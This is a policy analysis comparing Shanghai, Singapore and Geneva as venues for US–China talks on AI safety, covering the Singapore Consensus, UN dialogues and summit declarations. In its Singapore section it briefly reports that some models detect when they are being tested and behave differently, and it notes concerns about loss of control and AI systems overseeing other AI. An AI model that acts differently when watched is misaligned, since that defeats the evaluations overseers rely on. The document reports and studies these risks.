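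In 2025 a plenary session at the conference dealt with safety for the first time. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state-affiliated academy that evaluates models and helps write standards, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. On the sidelines, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres held a workshop under the Chatham House rule on early warning and crisis coordination. Fourteen months later the American and Chinese governments agreed on the incident channel. The workshop and the agreement cover similar subjects, but no public evidence links them.

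By 2026 much of the discussion had moved to AI agents and cyberattacks. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Sixth Tone that many experts feared misuse was developing faster than defences (*At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up*). Concordia AI launched a new version of its risk monitor at the conference and later reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold.

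The proposal that most impressed Graylin came from a session on cooperation over artificial general intelligence. Speakers argued that the two countries needed only a common way to classify incidents, report them and decide which were urgent, not the same laws. They cited as a precedent the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the American and Soviet navies used to avoid collisions while remaining adversaries.

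### Who can be met there

Foreign visitors to Shanghai can meet Chinese officials who do not usually attend expert meetings abroad. At the 2025 safety plenary, speakers included an executive vice mayor and Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning body. The NDRC had sent people to the official talks in Geneva, but the organisers of the IDAIS meetings in Europe reported no Chinese officials there. Chinese officials evidently travel for talks between governments, but they are more likely to attend a scientific meeting if it is held in China.

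Chinese laboratories are also easier to reach at meetings in China. The 2024 forum included the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety team for large models, and researchers from half a dozen universities. In 2025 the plenary added Zhang Li of CCID, an industrial research body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that Singer and colleagues describe as a small player in international AI policy. These people might have accepted invitations to Europe, but an organiser would have had to pay for many flights.

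People also spoke more frankly to visitors in private than on stage. People close to Chinese regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and that Chinese laboratories mostly treated it as compliance. Laboratory leaders said that nobody in government was pressing them to stop releasing open models, although Reuters and the Financial Times had reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions. Asia Society's account is more useful to an American negotiator than a list of speeches because it shows where the laboratories' priorities differ from the speeches.

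Chinese safety researchers gain standing from the event too. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* suggests that many people in the 2025 audiences were hearing ideas such as technical verification of an agreement for the first time. After Xi's speech, a leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that the remarks on safety "could have been written by me". A researcher in Beijing seeking funding for work on loss of control can now cite the president, which helps in a way no foreign statement could.

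### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The association organised the 2025 safety plenary, its first big public event since its launch in Paris that February. Its Chinese name means "network", and it is a coalition of existing institutions, unlike the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States created as new government bodies. Its members include the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua, whose address and telephone number it uses. Other countries' institutes had formed an international network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents the association as a way for China to claim a place alongside them.

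Observers disagree about whether anyone in the association can speak for the government. Geopolitechs called it a loose network with no secretariat or executive body, and suggested that Beijing might not have settled on an approach. Later in 2025, AI Frontiers reported that it had no dedicated staff or budget. But Huo told the plenary that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government", which Concordia AI identifies as the first public confirmation by an official. A note added in August 2025 to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) describes the association as China's official counterpart to the foreign institutes.

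The two descriptions are compatible, because a government can support a body without giving it any power. Triolo makes a similar point about Shanghai AI Laboratory, probably the most technically capable member. He found little public evidence that the lab could demand early access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its results affected regulators' approvals. The lab also builds its own models, so it would be testing its competitors. In the Sinica Podcast episode *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026), Triolo and Sacks discussed whether the Cyberspace Administration, the NDRC or somebody new was in charge of AI safety, and treated the question as unanswered.

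A foreign institute can still do useful technical work with the members. Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses evaluation software from the British institute, which makes results easier to compare. The foreign institute would need to talk to a regulator to get a promise about which models Chinese companies may release.

Before the 2025 conference, Singer and colleagues proposed it as an early test of the association's influence, based on how seriously top leaders treated frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The association did only modestly well. Li said much the same about safety as he had the year before. The plenary produced a new version of some voluntary company commitments, which added a promise to join international dialogues but dropped the earlier specific mention of AI agents. Concordia AI reported that five companies had joined the original 17, while AI Frontiers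 found DeepSeek missing from the second round. Xi's speech a year later was a much stronger signal, though the release of more capable models could explain it as well as the association's advice could.

### What foreign guests risk

Guests at a Chinese state event lend it some of their reputation. In the Foreign Ministry's account of the 2026 opening, the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, praised China and echoed "the initiatives and steps proposed by President Xi". Guterres may have intended only to congratulate his hosts, but the ministry chose how to summarise his remarks. In 2025 Xinhua quoted Schmidt on the "remarkable results" of Chinese models. His praise was especially valuable to Beijing because he had helped recommend tighter American export controls. The Shanghai Municipal Government's website also featured Reichert's "wow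 moment" over a pair of translating glasses, in *Where AI meets Shanghai* (2026).

American companies have mostly been present through former employees, such as Schmidt and Mundie. None of the speakers Concordia AI named at its 2024 forum worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, although Meserole represented their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 Washington made contact harder by putting the Beijing Academy of AI on the Entity List, which restricts transfers of American technology to the organisations on it. The academy had hosted IDAIS a year earlier. The listing does not forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers expects it to have a chilling effect because the limits on technical discussion are unclear. A company lawyer might reasonably ask whether explaining a safety test counts as a transfer. The rule would also apply to a meeting with the academy in Geneva,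 but it affects meetings in China more because organisers there need a local partner and now have one fewer to choose from.

Visas have been less of an obstacle since December 2024, when China began letting Americans on their way to a third country spend up to ten days in Shanghai without one. Electronic devices are a bigger worry. Chinese rules that took effect on 1 July 2024, three days before that year's conference, set out when state security officers may inspect them. Published accounts of the safety forums mention no inspections, but a company researcher with unreleased test results on a laptop has more to lose than a professor. Leaving one's phone at home is not very practical either. During hot weather at the 2026 exhibition, Sacks found that some companies gave cold water only to visitors who scanned a WeChat code to follow them.

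### Suspicion in Beijing and Washington

A Chinese venue seems to make people in Beijing less suspicious of the meeting, but not of the United States. Ministries and state laboratories put their names to sessions on loss of control and weapons, which they would probably not do if they thought the subject was an American trap. Yet the people Graylin met doubted that Washington would honour an agreement. Li and Xi both complained about American dominance from the main stage. That complaint reportedly took over the official talks in Geneva, but it did not take over the safety forums, partly because leaders had already made it elsewhere at the conference.

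It is harder to show that the venue raises suspicion in Washington. *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (Chen, Hall and Baptista, 2026) described Xi's speech as a challenge to American influence over the rules for AI, and few US officials would want to attend such a speech. But the Trump administration also dislikes global AI governance when others propose it, and American sponsors had left the Shanghai conference years before the speech.

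Trump went to Beijing in May 2026 and to Shenzhen in November, so a Chinese venue alone does not keep Americans away. In a bilateral meeting, Washington has a say over half of the agenda. At WAIC, an American official would have been one guest among representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, at the launch of a body that the United States had not joined. Dialogue organisers can avoid much of this problem without leaving Shanghai. Chinese, American and British institutions hosted the 2025 crisis workshop there while the experts were in town, and set their own agenda.

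## Singapore as host

Americans who would rather not appear at a Chinese state event can meet many of the same Chinese researchers in Singapore. Singapore is not a US treaty ally, and it has hosted delicate meetings before, including Xi Jinping's with Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou, in 2015 and Trump's with Kim Jong Un in 2018. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore and Switzerland as hosts for unofficial AI talks. Since 2025, Singapore's government has also convened a scientific meeting on AI safety, making it a more active host than Switzerland was in 2024.

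### What the ministers offer

In Beijing on 21 November 2026, at the end of a working visit to China, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said he wanted Singapore to be "a place that is open" to technology from different countries. He also said that Singapore and many other countries wanted to build bridges beyond the US–China rivalry, and that Singapore would have many chances to do so in 2027 as chair of ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc (Yew, 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*). He gave a commercial example of this openness: two Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, already run self-driving trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028.

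Other ministers have talked more about safety. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, spoke in September 2026 at a forum run by Business China, a nonprofit that promotes ties between the two countries. He wanted governments to find common ground on testing models, when extra safeguards should apply and how to report incidents. "We need communication channels that remain open, even when competition is intense," he said (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Tan compared Singapore's future in AI to its rise as a financial centre, which depended on foreign firms' confidence to operate there rather than on a large home market. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said no country could tackle AI safety alone (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

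The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN that month that it was too late to call for a halt, given the superpower rivalry and the money at stake. He suggested exploring a UN framework convention on AI safeguards instead. In a conversation with Kevin Rudd of Asia Society, he said that China had missed the industrial revolution, suffered a century of humiliation as a result, and had "absolutely no intention of missing it again" (Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A host with this view will expect Chinese delegates to interpret a request to slow down as asking China to fall behind.

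The ministers mostly describe Singapore as a place where companies, engineers and smaller countries can work with both the US and China, and its main achievement as a host is of that kind. None of this is an offer to mediate between the two governments.

### Writing the Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety researchers should study. An eight-member committee had written a draft beforehand. Three members worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua, two at Mila in Montreal and one in Singapore. The committee drew on the international scientific report that Bengio chairs and on research agendas from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and the British AI safety institute. The organisers sent the draft to every participant and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. The result was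 *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2025) describes it as a "living document", and a second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April, 11 countries | 18–19 May, 13 countries |
| Committee | 8 members, 2 from mainland Chinese institutions | 14 members, 4 from mainland Chinese institutions, plus Brian Tse of Concordia AI |
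| Main parts | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Companion text | None | Ten principles for managing AI agents |
| Chinese companies among the contributors | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| American-owned developers among the contributors | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
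| US federal agencies among the contributors | None | None |

The agenda follows the life cycle of an AI system. Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is, as well as secure facilities where outside auditors can examine a model without being able to steal it. Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and verify the result. Control covers monitoring a system once people are using it and intervening when it doesn't behave as intended.

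The 2025 Singapore Consensus placed research on society's resilience under control. The 2026 edition gave it its own part because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. This research includes faster repair of software flaws and the screening of DNA orders, so that a dangerous model does less damage if it gets out.

The new edition also covers problems that had become more pressing in the year since the last one. Some models could tell when they were being tested and behaved differently, which undermines the tests. Developers were using AI systems to oversee other AI systems, so their own staff might struggle to check the oversight. Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and warned that a major biological attack using AI might become possible within months or years.

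The companion text on agents (systems that act with little supervision) came from the same meeting. One of its principles is "least privilege", which means an agent gets only the access it needs for its task. For each principle, the text describes the relevant rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU.

Chinese involvement in running the exchange also grew. The 2025 writing team came from MIT, Mila and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean regulator. In 2026 Concordia AI supplied one of the three lead writers and shared the secretariat with IMDA and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Singapore provides the venue and much of the staff work but shares the drafting, an arrangement similar to the co-convening at IDAIS.

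### Why a research agenda is easier to agree on

The scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing declared that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The Singapore documents treat such red lines as a subject for study. The 2025 document lists developing technical red lines among the tasks for future research, and the 2026 document calls for researchers to define lines clear enough to apply. A participant can support that work without accepting that any existing model has crossed a line or that anyone has to stop development.

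The same difference appears in the two groups' positions on open-weight models. The IDAIS signatories in London wanted developers to delay some releases. The Singapore Consensus calls for better ways to test what a model could do if someone retrained it for harm, to filter dangerous material out of training data, and to make a model permanently forget what it has learned. An engineer at Alibaba, which releases open models, can endorse all of that without committing the company to withhold a model.

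Song and colleagues give a further reason, which they call "areas of mutual interest". Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash hurts the whole industry and a safety standard gives neither company an advantage. Song and colleagues think the same is true of some AI risk thresholds, evaluations and verification methods. Safety research also has a commercial motive. According to the 2026 paper, doubts about reliability are holding back the adoption of agents, so research that makes agents safer also makes them easier to sell.

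Limits on development would affect the two countries much less equally. If every company stopped today, the American ones would keep their lead, and a Chinese participant could reasonably see the proposal as containment. A limit also needs an exact threshold and a way to check compliance, whereas drafters can often settle a disagreement about research by adding a topic to the list.

The 2025 drafters made their work easier in other ways. They explained how they used their terms without claiming that their definitions were better than anyone else's. They defined intelligence, a term that had given the Brookings and Tsinghua teams much more trouble, as the "ability to accomplish goals." They also took part as individuals, so they didn't need a ministry to approve the wording.

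Reaching this agreement meant leaving out the subjects on which the two governments differ most. Both editions exclude research on AI policy and deal mainly with general-purpose systems. They don't settle who may buy advanced chips, which models a company may release or what should happen to a developer that ignores a warning. The 2026 edition comes closer to policy, with a guide to its priorities for policymakers and an acknowledgement that better methods will achieve little without stronger incentives and accountability. It also calls for research into chip-based mechanisms that could let a company, or even a state, prove that it is keeping a promise. Such research would be useful if the two governments ever agreed on a limit, but it doesn't make them any more likely to want one.

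A contributor's name is also weaker evidence of agreement than a signature. The text describes itself as a synthesis of "broad consensus", so some contributors may have disliked parts of it. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory sat on the 2026 committee but is not listed among the signatories of the 2025 IDAIS statement. As the head of a state-backed laboratory, he may have found it easier to put his name to a list of research topics than to that statement.

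Singapore has tried to put at least one of the research topics into practice. The 2026 edition recommends shared reporting of incidents, and in October, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, Wong proposed an international pilot. Countries would first agree on categories of incident and what to disclose, then test how to exchange the information securely (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Wong wanted to include near misses, which existing rules may not require anyone to report. Teo spoke of getting "a coalition of the willing" to start (Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Such a coalition can begin without the United States or China, but most developers of the most capable models are in those two countries.

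### Who came, and why

The contributor lists are the best evidence that Singapore can bring together people who seldom meet elsewhere. Only one employee of a leading American developer appears among the IDAIS signatories, while the 2025 Singapore list has 11 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It also has 13 from mainland Chinese institutions, eight of them from Tsinghua, but nobody from a Chinese company.

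By 2026 the number of Chinese participants had risen to 18, including staff from five companies. Two more came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state-affiliated body whose head had spoken about weapons risks at the 2025 Shanghai conference. Current employees of American and Chinese companies took part in the same exchange, which had not happened at the Shaikh Group's meetings and was rare in Shanghai.

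Some of these people had reason to be careful about meeting. Staff of American laboratories and a researcher from the Beijing Academy of AI contributed to the first edition, a month after the United States added the academy to its Entity List. Huawei, which contributed in 2026, has been on the list since 2019. The list's restrictions apply in Singapore too, but an exchange organised by a friendly government, with a published result, is probably easier to approve than a trip to a listed institution in Beijing.

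Other things could explain the attendance. The 2025 meeting took place alongside the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences, so many researchers were already in the city. In 2026 that conference was in Brazil and the exchange still attracted more than 100 people, which suggests that the overlap was helpful but not essential. The organisers also drew on an existing network. Three of the four IDAIS conveners sat on the first committee, and all four sat on the second.

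The Chinese companies appeared in the year Concordia AI joined the secretariat and the month Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue, so Tse's contacts or the improvement in US–China relations may have mattered more than the location. No published account identifies anyone who came to Singapore after refusing to go elsewhere, and a list of contributors wouldn't show who declined an invitation.

The American government is the most clearly absent party. Wancore's *Singapore's vision for AI safety bridges the US-China divide*, a repost of a Wired article, reports that experts from the American and Chinese safety institutes attended in 2025. However, that year's contributors included people from the British, French, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean institutes but none from the American one. Someone from the American institute may have attended without being named. CAICT took part in 2026, so the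 Chinese state was closer to the exchange than the US government was, as at IDAIS.

Participants from both countries have praised the result. Xue Lan called the first edition "a promising sign that the global community is coming together", and Max Tegmark said that American companies had sent people because they wanted to share their safety concerns (Euronews (2025)). Both men sat on the drafting committee, so their approval is not independent.

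### No official talks so far

Singapore is not known to have hosted any official US–China talks on AI. The first round took place in Geneva. In September 2026 Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, discussed AI at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). A month later the two sides were preparing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen (The Star, *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks*, 2026). Singapore could have handled the logistics. But the two governments were on good enough terms in 2026 to visit each other, and leaders' meetings gave them deadlines that a trip to Singapore would not have.

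The Shangri-La Dialogue is sometimes mentioned as a possible venue for talks on military AI. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, has run this defence summit in Singapore since 2002, and American and Chinese military leaders often attend. But none of the participants who have described how the AI talks came about say the summit played a part. A convenient venue also does little when one side doesn't want to talk. In 2023 Beijing turned down an American request for the two defence ministers to meet at the summit. The Chinese minister, Li Shangfu, was under US sanctions at the time, and the two men only shook hands.

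Singapore's exchange may be more useful as a supplement to official talks than as a site for them. Lim and Kok identify the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the plans for an incident channel. The exchange, by contrast, includes company researchers from both countries but no American officials. If the two governments need engineers to agree on what counts as a serious incident, many of the right people have already worked on the same document.

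### Ties to both sides

Singapore's neutrality rests on close relations with both powers rather than on distance from them. American ships and aircraft use its bases under a 1990 agreement that Trump renewed in 2019. China is Singapore's largest trading partner. The two countries have run a joint industrial park in Suzhou for more than 30 years, and they began negotiations to upgrade their free trade agreement during Wong's visit in November 2026.

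Singapore's position in AI governance is similarly mixed. Its safety institute belongs to the international network that the United States helped to found and China is not in, and in October 2026 its government agreed to hold technical exchanges with Anthropic. China has invited Singapore to join WAICO, the organisation that Xi launched in Shanghai. According to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026), Singapore was considering the invitation in September, and ASEAN had no common position on either WAICO or the American-led Pax Silica.

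Singapore's IMDA and China's CAICT have compared their governance frameworks item by item, so that a company operating in both countries can avoid duplicating compliance work. Singapore had already matched its testing framework with the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Someone could now use the Singaporean framework to find where American and Chinese requirements overlap, although neither government has agreed to accept the other's tests.

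This balance is hardest to keep over chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, in response to fears that companies were sending chips on to China or letting Chinese firms use them remotely. Much of the attention fell on Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, which the company denies.

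Singapore's government replied that it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws. Its home affairs ministry also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help Singapore's investigations despite repeated requests, as Ng reports. Wong still offered to help the US check how companies in Singapore use the chips. By 1 December Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, was praising Singapore's cooperation and saying he wanted it to "shape the standard" for trusted data centres (Garekar (2026), in *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*).

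This episode could count against Singapore in both Washington and Beijing. American critics can argue that chips may have leaked through Singapore, while Chinese critics can object that its government helps the United States enforce export controls they regard as containment. Switzerland had no part in the export control dispute when it hosted talks in Geneva, but a Chinese delegation in Singapore could also raise the host's own inspections.

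Beijing has not appeared to object to the new rule so far. Xi received Wong in Shenzhen four days after it came out, and Premier Li Qiang met him in Beijing the next day. According to Singapore's foreign ministry, Wong and Li discussed international coordination on AI safety and welcomed the work by IMDA and CAICT. This is good evidence that China wants to work with Singapore on AI, but only indirect evidence that Chinese officials would choose Singapore for talks with the United States, because neither Wong nor Li is reported to have raised the idea.

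## UN bodies in Geneva and the international AI summits

Singapore invites individual researchers and shares the drafting with them. United Nations bodies convene meetings in Geneva, and every government may speak at the largest ones. The UN was not involved in the Shaikh Group's private meetings there in 2023 or in the official US–China talks of 2024.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held a two-day conference on AI, security and ethics in Geneva in June 2026. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed on 6 and 7 July. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets telecoms standards, then ran its AI for Good summit in the same exhibition centre (Digital Watch, *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre*, 2026).

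| | UNIDIR conference | Global Dialogue | AI for Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Military and security uses of AI | Discussion among all UN members, companies and civil society | Applications, standards and testing |
| Some Americans taking part | David Edelman, former official | Katie Strickland, White House adviser; Brad Smith, Microsoft | Executives on a new ITU commission |
| Some Chinese taking part | Xiao Qian, Tsinghua | Li Lecheng, industry minister | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) |
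| Result | Exchange of ideas | Co-chairs' summary | An initiative on testing models; first meeting of the commission |

The Global Dialogue drew more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states sat at the same table, but 193 is better read as the number entitled to attend. AI for Good is bigger, and Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, put the previous year's summit at more than 10,000 people from around 170 countries.

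### Whether anyone discusses frontier risk

At the UNIDIR conference, Edelman and Xiao described the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue to an international audience. Edelman told Brookings that he sensed a lot of anxiety there about where the US–China security relationship was heading. In the hallways, someone told him that AI needed its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose head also addressed the conference. Edelman thought the idea had "great clarity" but doubted that an international organisation could keep up with the technology when national governments were struggling to. He also pointed out that no state has a monopoly on AI, and that intergovernmental bodies generally leave companies out. He expected conversations between the US and China to stay at the forefront.

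AI for Good deals mostly with useful applications, but speakers also discuss frontier risk. At the 2025 summit, Brian Tse of Concordia AI listed misuse, accidents, loss of control and wider social disruption as the main frontier risks, according to Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025). In 2026 CAICT, which had contributed to Singapore's research agenda two months earlier, used the summit to invite organisations worldwide to pool their resources for testing models. The ITU's new commission includes heads of state and executives such as Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, though it would be a promising place to discuss dangerous models. None of the executives Tanner and colleagues name works for a Chinese company, but their list is partial.

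The Global Dialogue had the most senior officials but the least room for conversation. Ministers read short statements one after another, and on the second day the chair apologised to delegations that had run out of time to speak. Li proposed equal rights for all countries to develop AI, more open-source cooperation, and standards based on broad consensus, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* transcript. He mentioned "unforeseen risk" without naming any. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that Strickland spoke about adoption and growth, and argued that companies often understand AI's development better than governments do. There is little sign that the Americans and Chinese addressed each other, or that either government used its statement to discuss loss of control.

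UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify them, according to a speaker the next morning in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Jaan Tallinn, the largest known individual donor to the IDAIS dialogues, warned the closing panel that companies were using their own AI to speed up AI development and risked losing control of it. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, he said that international pressure could let companies progress at a safer pace, since some of their leaders would like to slow down but feel unable to.

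The UN's scientific panel on AI comes closest to a joint American and Chinese study of AI risk. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, whose 40 members include two Americans and two Chinese. Its preliminary report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged. The panel may give officials from both countries the same facts, but the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

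Little of this reached the Dialogue's conclusions. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None deals specifically with frontier models. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

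Many delegations also saw the United States and China as a shared problem. Saudi Arabia's minister complained that two countries held 90% of the world's computing power and AI patents. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) presents the meeting as about the gap between the "AI superpowers" and everyone else. That agenda is reasonable for 193 countries, but it leaves little time for what the two powers need to settle between themselves.

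Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, made a proposal that could still help the US and China. She asked for "minimal viable interoperability" by the 2027 session, including shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that countries could exchange. The US–China incident channel needs much the same groundwork. Smaller meetings during the week may also have been more useful than the speeches. Xiao writes in *China's vision for global AI governance* that she attended several closed-door policy dialogues in Geneva that month (Xiao, 2026).

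### The "main channel" and its American critics

Li told the Global Dialogue that China had consistently supported the UN as the "primary channel" for AI governance. Jia Guide, China's ambassador in Geneva, also called the UN the main channel and said countries had the right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026)). He did not name the United States, but the remark resembles China's usual complaint about American pressure.

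At the UN, China can also object to the export controls alongside other countries. Li praised a "group of friends" that promotes AI capacity-building in developing countries. Speaking for the group, Zambia's ambassador urged states not to apply unilateral economic measures that break international law and asked for stable supply chains. This was a broader version of the objection that Chinese diplomats had to raise themselves in the 2024 bilateral talks, and its wording did not disrupt the Dialogue.

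The Trump administration has opposed much of this work. When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, only the United States pushed back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. On 19 November Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that Washington opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi asked for coordination on AI security risks at their meeting there. By the Chinese account, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence". He appears to object more to global rules than to talking with China.

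In 2024 the United States was still willing to work with China on AI through the UN. China backed the American resolution on AI at the General Assembly in March, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on capacity-building in July. Neither resolution was binding.

The UN probably qualifies as a neutral host, even if China prefers it. China may like the UN because it gets a fairer hearing there than in a group of American allies. But Washington has no evident objection to using the UN's meeting rooms, and the ITU has had both a Chinese and an American secretary-general in the past decade.

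The UN is harder to call a neutral convener. The General Assembly decides the Dialogue's mandate, and developing countries, many of which share China's priorities, have most of the votes. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has also presented Guterres as a supporter of Xi's proposals in Shanghai, which will not reassure a US official who suspects the UN of favouring Beijing. For now, the UN could offer the two governments a place to meet during a larger event, but it is poorly placed to write their agenda.

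Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among experts who reached a similar view. One expert thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing efforts instead of creating new rules. The group doubted that the General Assembly could achieve much without American and Chinese cooperation on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. The Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, but it has no mandate yet for a third session and may not continue.

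### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged UN members to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

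The next day he took the proposal to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called the use of AI in nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe" and said that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi had already affirmed the second point in Lima, so the two powers could support it again without conceding much.

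The independent oversight will be much harder to obtain. Trump rejected global regulation four days before the Barbados speech. Beijing supports the UN as the main channel, but that doesn't commit it to letting outside evaluators examine Chinese models. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do nearly all the persuading.

### What the two powers signed

Countries other than the United States and China have hosted a separate series of AI summits since 2023. The summit declarations are voluntary, but they provide a simple record of when the two governments were willing to endorse the same text.

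| Summit or text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023: Bletchley Declaration | Attended, signed | Attended, signed |
| Seoul, South Korea, May 2024: ministerial statement | Attended, signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Paris, France, February 2025: statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Attended, did not sign | Attended, signed |
| New Delhi, India, February 2026: New Delhi Declaration | Attended, signed | Attended, signed |
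| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

A host's relations with the United States and China do not explain well whether the two countries signed its summit's text. China attended the summits in Britain, South Korea and France, all American allies, and signed two of the texts. The United States refused to sign in Paris. Both countries signed in India, which is allied with neither and has a border dispute with China, but both had also signed in Britain.

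Hosts still control the invitations. Britain invited China to Bletchley despite objections from some of its own politicians, then held a smaller session, without China, on testing models. China's absence from the resulting statement on testing is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing would have accepted.

China signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", so it does not avoid every text about extreme risks. It did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement, which went further: ministers agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. Beijing has not explained its refusal, but it may not have wanted to commit to thresholds that a mostly Western group would define. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did sign a set of safety commitments in Seoul alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China also declined the text of a separate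 conference on military AI held in Seoul that September.

The focus of the Paris summit moved from safety to inclusion, sustainability and access for developing countries, all familiar themes of Chinese diplomacy. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech there against excessive regulation and partnerships with authoritarian governments. The United States refused to sign the summit declaration, which China supported. Britain also refused, partly because it found the text too vague on global governance and national security, so the American refusal was not simply a reaction to China's support.

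The change of government in Washington matters too, since the Biden administration would probably have signed in Paris. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the Trump administration signed in New Delhi a year later. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation there, said the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, but it could still sign because the declaration was voluntary and largely about spreading AI's benefits. China had the same leadership throughout, so its decisions must have differed because of the texts, the invitations or the state of relations at the time.

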